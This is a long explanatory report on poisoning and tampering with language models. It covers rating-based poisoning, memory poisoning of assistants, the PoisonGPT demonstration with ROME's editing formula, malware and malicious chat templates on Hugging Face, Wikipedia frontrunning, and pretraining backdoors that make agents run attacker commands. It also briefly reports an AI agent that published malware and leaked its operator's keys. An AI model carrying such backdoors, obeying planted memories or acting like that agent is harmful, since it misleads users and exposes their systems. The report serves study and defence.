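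The attack worked better when it strengthened something the model already tended to do. Hillel and colleagues rewarded code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote such code in 60% of its answers to open programming requests, presumably because its training data already contained plenty of it. The attack also worked well with fake financial news, at least in the multiple-choice test, where the rate at which the model chose false headlines rose from 34% to 80.7%.

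Adding honest ratings gave little protection. The effect on the financial news became statistically significant at about 100 poisoned ratings, and the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time with 10,000 clean ratings alongside them. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. But with a common alternative training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack succeeded only about 11% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

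This work does not show that a deployed chatbot is vulnerable to this attack. Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5, which gave the false sentence 43% of the time, but this only shows that it followed the coin-flip instruction. They did not retrain it, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Two hundred prompts about coin flips from one account should be easy to notice, and a company could limit how much any account contributes to training. An attacker could respond by spreading the ratings over many accounts and varying the prompts, but Hillel and colleagues did not test whether this would get past such defenses.

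### Grok in July 2025

Users' words can also steer a chatbot that doesn't learn from them. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that sits upstream of the chatbot and is "independent of the underlying language model". The update was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online.

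According to the statement, which The Post Millennial also reprinted, the update had restored outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that this left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. By this account, the posts influenced Grok as part of the text it read when replying.

If xAI is right, this was not data poisoning, because the posts changed Grok's input and not its weights. It probably wasn't prompt injection either, since the word "existing" suggests that people had written the posts to each other without trying to steer Grok.

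This explanation comes only from xAI, which had an interest in blaming old code. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had recently told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks Grok's training, which included X posts, probably also played a part. But this would be poisoning only if someone had planted or altered the training material on purpose, and there is no sign that anyone did.

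### False entries in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. Anyone who can add to these saved facts can influence those conversations without changing the model's weights.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this as advertising. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the second instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

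Over 60 days, Microsoft looked through links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how often an assistant saved the entry or changed its advice because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some tricks reported earlier no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot.

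Microsoft and MITRE ATLAS call planting an entry in an assistant's memory "memory poisoning", but it is not data poisoning as NIST defines it. The entry affects one person's assistant and deleting it should remove the influence, whereas a poisoned training round affects everyone and no user can undo it. A planted entry still lasts longer than an ordinary prompt injection, which normally ends with the conversation.

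Researchers have since demonstrated the same weakness in AI agents, which can act on a person's behalf as well as give advice. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories to influence what an agent later says and does. Another attack, MemGhost, did this with a single email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information 49% of the time, according to *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026). TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that an agent may also store hidden text from a web page as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

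A planted memory could in principle become training data. An advertisement planted this way would begin to affect the model's weights if it led the assistant to recommend a company, the user gave that answer a thumbs up, and the operator trained on the rating. None of these reports describes this happening.

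## PoisonGPT: writing a false fact into a language model

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security published a language model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model was a copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights. Mithril called it PoisonGPT, but the demonstration used model editing and impersonation, not poisoned data.

### What Mithril did

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The school chooses GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and downloads what looks like a copy from Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the chatbot answers Gagarin. It answers other questions normally, so the school has little reason to suspect anything.

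Mithril prepared the model in four steps:

1. It downloaded the real GPT-J-6B from EleutherAI's page.
2. It wrote a short request with a subject ("first man who landed on the moon"), a sentence to complete ("The first man who landed on the moon was") and a new answer ("Yuri Gagarin").
3. It ran ROME, a published editing method, which turned the request into a change to the weights.
4. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

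Huynh and Hardouin then compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They argued that if Hugging Face had screened uploads with this test, a threshold that let the original through would also have let the edited copy through.

Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced what it had done. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload. Mithril later offered the model under its own name for testing.

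Nobody reported being misled. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. That is plausible, partly because the fake page carried a warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though the warning didn't mention the false fact. The warning also made PoisonGPT a poor test of whether impersonation works.

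Huynh told Vice that the consequences were minor, but the company had warned in its blog post of edited models "shaking entire democracies". In the same post, it invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a product meant to prove which data and code had produced a model. A Hugging Face spokesperson said Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour. Mithril's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and other researchers have tested the same editing method on the same model.

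### How ROME looks for a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it mainly to study how language models store facts, but warned that people could also use it to add misinformation to a model.

A model like GPT-J passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and the layer adds to this state in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part does a calculation on each token separately.

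To find out which of these states matter for a particular fact, Meng and colleagues used a technique they call causal tracing. Suppose the model correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers run it three times:

1. In the clean run, they record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model probably loses the answer.
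3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored state must carry information that the model uses to produce the answer. The size of the effect is a simple difference:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored state) − P(Seattle, with noise only)

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, could recover 8.7 of them. At this token, restoring the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

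They inferred from this that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name. They also inferred that attention in later layers then carries the relevant piece to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

Other researchers have questioned how precisely tracing can locate a fact. *But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post about experiments with ROME, points out that the tracing restored ten layers at a time, so it couldn't show that a fact is stored in any single layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts this way and editing them.

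This dispute matters more to people studying how models work than to an attacker, who only needs the edit to succeed. ROME doesn't trace each new fact. For GPT-J, it edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on averages over many facts, so Mithril could change what the model said about the moon landing without finding where it stored that fact.

### How ROME changes a fact

The feed-forward part of a layer contains two large tables of weights, or matrices. The first helps turn the token's hidden state into a list of numbers that Meng and colleagues call a key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value. They treat W as a memory in which the key represents a subject and the value represents the information stored about it. Changing a fact then means changing W so that the subject's key produces a new value.

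ROME first computes k*, the key for the subject. It generates 50 random snippets of text, each 2 to 10 tokens long, puts each one before the subject's name, and averages the keys at the subject's last token. In Mithril's request, the subject's last word is "moon", but the model has processed the whole phrase by that point, so the key should represent "first man who landed on the moon" and not the moon in general.

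ROME finds the new value, v*, by searching for a list of numbers that would make "Yuri Gagarin" a likely continuation if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes a sentence of the form "[subject] is a", which helps preserve the subject's other properties. No weights change during this search.

ROME then calculates a new matrix, W', in a single step:

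W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the gap between the target value and the value the layer currently gives. C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*, and of all the matrices that would do this, W' changes the other stored values least, as measured by squared error. The method is called "rank-one" because the correction is one column multiplied by one row.

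For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns any key unchanged. Let k* be (1, 0) and v* be (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Adding the correction to W gives W', with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
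| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works and doesn't change the unrelated subject's value, because that subject's key doesn't overlap with k*. The similar key has a first coordinate of 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the correction, which changes its value by (−0.6, 0.6). This unintended change happens because the same matrix handles every key, so editing the value for one key also changes the values for any keys that overlap with it.

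C affects which keys this leak changes most. Suppose k* is (0.6, 0.8) instead. If C is the identity, the key (0, 1) receives 80% of the correction and (1, 0) receives 60%. Now let C have 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that ordinary text uses the second coordinate much more than the first. The shares become about 38% for (0, 1) and 115% for (1, 0). The formula thus changes the common key less and the rare one more. That is sensible if the aim is to do little harm overall, but it may also move the damage to where fewer people will notice it.

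### How well the false fact takes hold

Huynh and Hardouin write that the edited model is accurate on every prompt except the target. Meng and colleagues' own results for GPT-J are good but don't support a claim that strong. They made 2,000 false edits, one at a time, and checked after each whether the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. It did for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of reworded ones.

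They also checked neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. For example, if an edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's language. After editing with ROME, the true answer remained more likely than the false one for 78.9% of such prompts, compared with 83.0% before editing. Retraining one layer on the false statement inserted the falsehood just as reliably but lowered that figure to 10.3%. ROME is therefore the better tool for changing one fact without attracting attention.

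These tests compare only two possible answers, so a model can pass them even if it would write an answer that is neither of them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their own answers and had another language model judge them. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct words of the answer as it wrote, or cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, and both practices hide mistakes.

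Yang and colleagues tried a slightly revised version of ROME on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using false facts from the collection Meng and colleagues used. The models gave the false answer to 84–88% of the original prompts but only 42–49% of reworded ones. They didn't test GPT-J, so these rates don't apply directly to PoisonGPT, but they suggest that its answer to the moon question depends heavily on the wording. Huynh and Hardouin show the false answer to one question and give no success rate.

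An edit also works in only one direction. According to Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Mithril attached its falsehood to the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" rather than to Neil Armstrong's name, so a student who asked the model what Armstrong was famous for would probably still get an answer about the moon landing.

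The tests in *But is it really in Rome?*, mostly on GPT-2, show how much an edit's effect depends on the exact wording of the prompt. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, the model said English when the prompt named her, but still said French when it identified her by one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage" but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar. The results varied with the prompts, and the author wanted to run more tests. Still, they fit the formula, in which the edit spreads to nearby keys whether or not the change makes sense.

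In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model edited to give a new fact also updates the facts that follow from it. For instance, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, the model should also name different siblings. They counted only edits that had worked and asked only about facts the model had known beforehand, so a failure meant that the edit hadn't carried over properly to related facts.

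After editing with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of these logical consequences right when the subjects were chosen at random, but only 5.5% when they were popular. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because the model stores so many related facts that would all have to change. The moon landing is surely a popular subject. Gagarin died in March 1968, sixteen months before the landing, so a student who asked a few follow-up questions would probably run into a contradiction.

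When an edit fails to carry over, the model may give another wrong answer instead of the true one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on each of three models, and the model had kept its original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer or said something like "unknown". *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) describes models that repeat the new answer in response to questions it doesn't fit. After an edit that made Syria the answer to one question about a person, a model might also answer "Syria" when asked what language the person spoke.

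Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, measured this kind of spillover with GPT-J and ROME, the combination Mithril used. Like Meng and colleagues, they found that the edited model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for 79% of neighbouring facts. When they put the edited statement before each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", the figure dropped to 33%.

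Some of this drop comes from the false statement in the prompt, which also lowered the original model's score from 83% to 63%. But the edited model's score fell much further. In one example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a smaller model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the museum then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

This could be a problem for PoisonGPT's imaginary school. A chatbot normally receives the earlier part of a conversation along with each new question, so once a student has asked about the moon landing, its later answers might wrongly mention Gagarin. However, neither Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues nor Mithril tested whole conversations.

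*But is it really in Rome?* reports that ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance suffered, which would limit an attacker who wanted to rewrite many facts. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across the methods they tested fell to about 10%. However, MEMIT, a later method from Meng and colleagues, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

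### What ToxiGen could and couldn't detect

ToxiGen was an odd choice for this experiment because getting the moon landing wrong doesn't make a model more toxic. The scores would probably have been close even if Mithril had changed many facts. The 0.1% difference shows that the edit hadn't wrecked the model's ability to do an unrelated task, but it is very little evidence of whether a test of factual knowledge would have caught the edit.

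Even so, Mithril's broader point is probably right. One wrong answer would lower a model's score on a 1,000-question factual benchmark by only 0.1 percentage points, and the score wouldn't change at all if no question was about the moon. Someone who suspected that fact could find the edit in seconds by asking about it, and could then check for spillover by asking about other astronauts. But a person checking a new model doesn't know which of its millions of facts to suspect.

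People can also check a model for tampering without guessing which fact was changed. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit may reveal which layer someone changed. Developers can sign their model files so that users can confirm they have the original.

### Editing as a way to inject misinformation

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat much more thoroughly than Mithril did. It used five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna. The false claims included common ones, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and specialist ones, such as that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination, the process that insulates nerve fibres.

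They compared ROME, fine-tuning a single layer on the falsehood, and in-context editing, which puts the false statement into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For each falsehood, they asked a standard question, a reworded version, and a question that tested an implication. For the vaccine claim, the implication question was "What do immunizations contain?"

The table gives the share of answers that contained the falsehood, averaged over the five models.

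| Method and type of falsehood | Standard question | Reworded question | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, common | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| ROME, specialist | 65% | 48% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, common | 60% | 45% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning, specialist | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| In-context editing, common | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| In-context editing, specialist | 89% | 83% | 53% |

Success rates varied widely between models. On standard questions about common falsehoods, ROME succeeded 90% of the time with Llama 3, up from 1% before the edit, but only 45% of the time with Alpaca. Fine-tuning varied even more, from 29% to 88%. An attacker could try several models and methods and upload the most successful result, so the high scores may matter more than the averages.

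The drop for reworded questions is similar to what Yang and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues found that specialist falsehoods were generally harder to inject, especially when the question tested an implication. This is mildly reassuring, because many people would notice if a chatbot got the moon landing wrong, but few could recognise the specialist falsehoods that ROME inserts less reliably. Still, a 65% success rate on specialist questions would be dangerous if the subject were, say, the dose of a medicine.

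In-context editing worked best overall, which agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that a statement in the prompt produced more consistent changes than ROME did. It isn't model editing in the sense used here because it doesn't change the weights, so uploading a weights file wouldn't pass it on. The result also suggests a possible defence. If text in the prompt can override what a model has learned, a chatbot that retrieves an accurate web page about the moon landing may give the right answer despite the edit, though none of these experiments tested this.

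Chen and colleagues then checked whether the edits were easy to notice. Inserting a falsehood into Llama 3 with ROME lowered its score on one test of general knowledge from 62.4% to 61.1%, and on another from 35.8% to 35.2%. Edits that corrected mistakes had similarly small effects, so one couldn't tell a malicious edit from a helpful one by these scores. This is better evidence than the ToxiGen comparison because the tests at least concern knowledge and each figure is an average over five edits.

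Chen and colleagues also found that an edit can have wide side effects. They used ROME to insert single sexist sentences into Llama 3, such as one saying that a student who is poor at maths is female. On a separate test of social bias, the share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% for questions about gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% for questions about race. The edits barely changed the knowledge scores, but a tester who ran the bias benchmark on the original and edited models would have seen the difference. They report these bias scores only for edits that insert biased sentences, so we don't know whether an edit about the moon or vaccines would have a comparable effect.

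### Fake models on public hubs

Impersonation, which Mithril described as optional, was the weaker part of the demonstration. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its Hugging Face page, so Mithril had to rely on people misspelling the name. Huynh conceded to Vice that hardly anyone would drop the "h" by accident. A real attacker might do better to publish an edited model openly as an improved version of a well-known one, since many people share adapted models and users expect them to differ from the original.

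Impersonation has since become a real problem on Hugging Face, mostly as a way to spread malware. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, identified no case in which attackers had used a lookalike name there. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 14 deliberately malicious model files on the site. Nine contained the same code, which opened a connection giving an outsider access to the user's computer.

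The largest impersonation described so far came in May 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and added an instruction to run a file that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake topped Hugging Face's list of trending models and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Most of these downloads were probably fake, since 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the page had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. But the inflated numbers may have persuaded real people to trust the page, and the attacker didn't need anyone to mistype a name.

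The cases from late 2026 are similar. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes counterfeit copies of the Chinese model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose files were a program for stealing login details. The agent tested the program on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 pages involved on the same day, and the security company that discovered them found no real victims.

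Criminals have reason to prefer this approach because a stolen password is worth money right away, while a false answer about history earns nothing unless somebody wants people to believe it. Propagandists, or companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products, are more likely to use fact editing, and they would have good reason to keep it secret.

None of these reports describes a model with an edited fact, but the investigators were looking for harmful code, so this is only weak evidence that such models aren't in circulation. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Some had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, in a part that the software running the model doesn't read. The scan also checked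 chat templates, which are small programs stored with a model that format each conversation into text for the model.

The malicious templates added instructions that the user never saw. One set included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. An attacker could presumably use a template to add a false statement instead. This would amount to in-context editing, the most successful method in Chen and colleagues' tests, and the statement would be distributed with the model file without any change to the weights.

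Düzgün also released a tool that removes hidden programs and malicious templates from a model file. It would probably remove a falsehood planted in a template, but it deliberately leaves the weights unchanged, so a cleaned copy of PoisonGPT would still generate the claim that Gagarin landed on the moon.

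## How much planted text it takes to corrupt a language model

To poison a language model, an attacker has to get enough planted text into the training data to change what the model does. The best-known finding is that 250 documents can be enough, even for a model with 13 billion weights. That finding is solid for the attack the researchers tested, a hidden trigger that makes the model write gibberish. Attacks that are more useful to an attacker have generally needed far more text, and a false claim about a well-known subject also has to compete with all the accurate text about it in the training data.

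### Getting text into the training data

Most research on poisoning assumes the attacker already controls part of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get that control.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million pictures with their captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. The attack goes as follows:

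1. The dataset's makers record an address while it holds a harmless picture.
2. The website's owner lets the domain name expire.
3. The attacker buys the domain and puts a different picture at the same address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, cost no more than $60 a year. Some attacks need fewer. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it, the model misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time.

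They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, to see whether anyone still downloaded these lists. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

Split-view poisoning is probably a greater danger to image generators than to chatbots. Common Crawl keeps its own copies of pages, so buying a domain today doesn't change the text it collected last year.

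Frontrunning poisoning suits text better. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the complete copies that it publishes twice a month. An attacker makes a false edit just before Wikipedia copies the page, and the published copy keeps the edit even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. The copying goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, which makes the timing predictable:

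expected time = start of this copy + (time Wikipedia reached the page last time − start of the last copy)

If Wikipedia reached a page seven hours into making its last copy of the site, an attacker can predict that it will reach the page at about the same point in the next one, and edit the page shortly before then. These predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes. An edit made too late misses the copy, while one made too early gives moderators time to undo it. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

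They worked this out from edit histories and made no edits themselves. They expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calculated that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up as much as 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reported that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 dataset. The same attack would then reach about 0.004% of the documents.

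### What dataset makers have changed

Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The most popular download tool can now discard any picture whose hash doesn't match the one in the dataset.

This stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would throw away most of the available data, which gives developers a reason to leave it switched off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

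For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of corrections made in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report a change to the procedure.

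Neither fix helps with ordinary web pages, where an attacker can often just leave a comment. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would survive the journey into a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

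0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. But most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 times, which is easy to automate. The estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, which have no moderators or spam filters, and sampled only pages that Common Crawl had visited.

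### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether corrupting a larger model takes more poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each combination of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each test three times, for 72 models in all.

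Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this attack mainly because they could measure its effect without further training, though someone might use it to make a chatbot useless on certain pages.

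They measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives each token a probability of one in ten. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

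The attack did not require a fixed percentage of the training text. Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar attack worked at rates down to about 0.001%. At that rate, with documents of the length used here, the smallest model would need about 70 documents and the largest about 1,500. But 100 documents were too few for the smallest model, and 250 were enough for the largest.

The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, starting to produce gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents, particularly in the runs with 500. Halfway through training, each model had processed about half of its poisoned documents, though the largest had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

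Souly and colleagues then tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

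The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

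The number of documents is therefore the better measure for this kind of attack, at least for models with up to 13 billion weights. Current models can be far larger, and none of the experiments described here involved pretraining one above that size. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish models after pretraining but before any further training.

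### What survives later training

Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether poison from pretraining survives those rounds. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Then they trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, to make them helpful and safe. They tried four attacks separately:

| Attack | What the poisoned text teaches | Result after later training |
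|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Write nonsense after a trigger | Survived, affecting up to 100% of answers |
| Prompt theft | Repeat the user's or developer's private text after a trigger | Survived, and worked better in larger models |
| Jailbreak | Obey harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| False or biased beliefs | Prefer one product, or give one wrong fact, with no trigger | Survived |

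The gibberish attack still clearly worked with the poison reduced to 0.001%. It was the only one of the four attacks tested at lower rates, so the figure doesn't apply to the other three.

The failure of the jailbreak is encouraging because safety training is supposed to prevent that behaviour. Backdoors had survived safety training in earlier experiments, but researchers had installed those by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues planted theirs in the pretraining data, which is a more realistic attack for an outsider. The trigger often made their models write incoherent text, however, so the poison still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer.

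Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and didn't draw a general rule from them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a dangerous backdoor can survive a full modern training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to respond to a trigger by downloading and running a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was an odd string of punctuation, and another was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on some people's machines.

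With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the 4-billion-weight model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the requests that contained such a path, and on 50.9% with a single try. Later training with example answers, paired answers and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, barely reduced the attack's success.

Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked much better than imitation chats showing an assistant obeying it. The chats succeeded on only 3.2% of the same requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as a fact from prose but as a pattern of replies from chats, and that later training on clean chats can easily overwrite such a pattern. If that is right, the more effective poison also looks more like a normal web page.

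### When 250 documents are too few

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of planted text. The table shows how often the attack worked at the end of training, again counting it as a success if any of 32 tries worked. Every figure except the 92.7% comes from a single run.

| Weights | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Odd string | 40 billion | 250 | 0% |
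| 1.7 billion | Odd string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Odd string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | Odd string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Odd string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | File path | 100 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 4 billion | File path | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 92.7% |

This doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because running a particular command in the right situation is harder to learn than writing nonsense. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so matching the amount of poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used would take roughly 2,100 of them. But even 2,500 had almost no effect, so length alone can't explain the gap.

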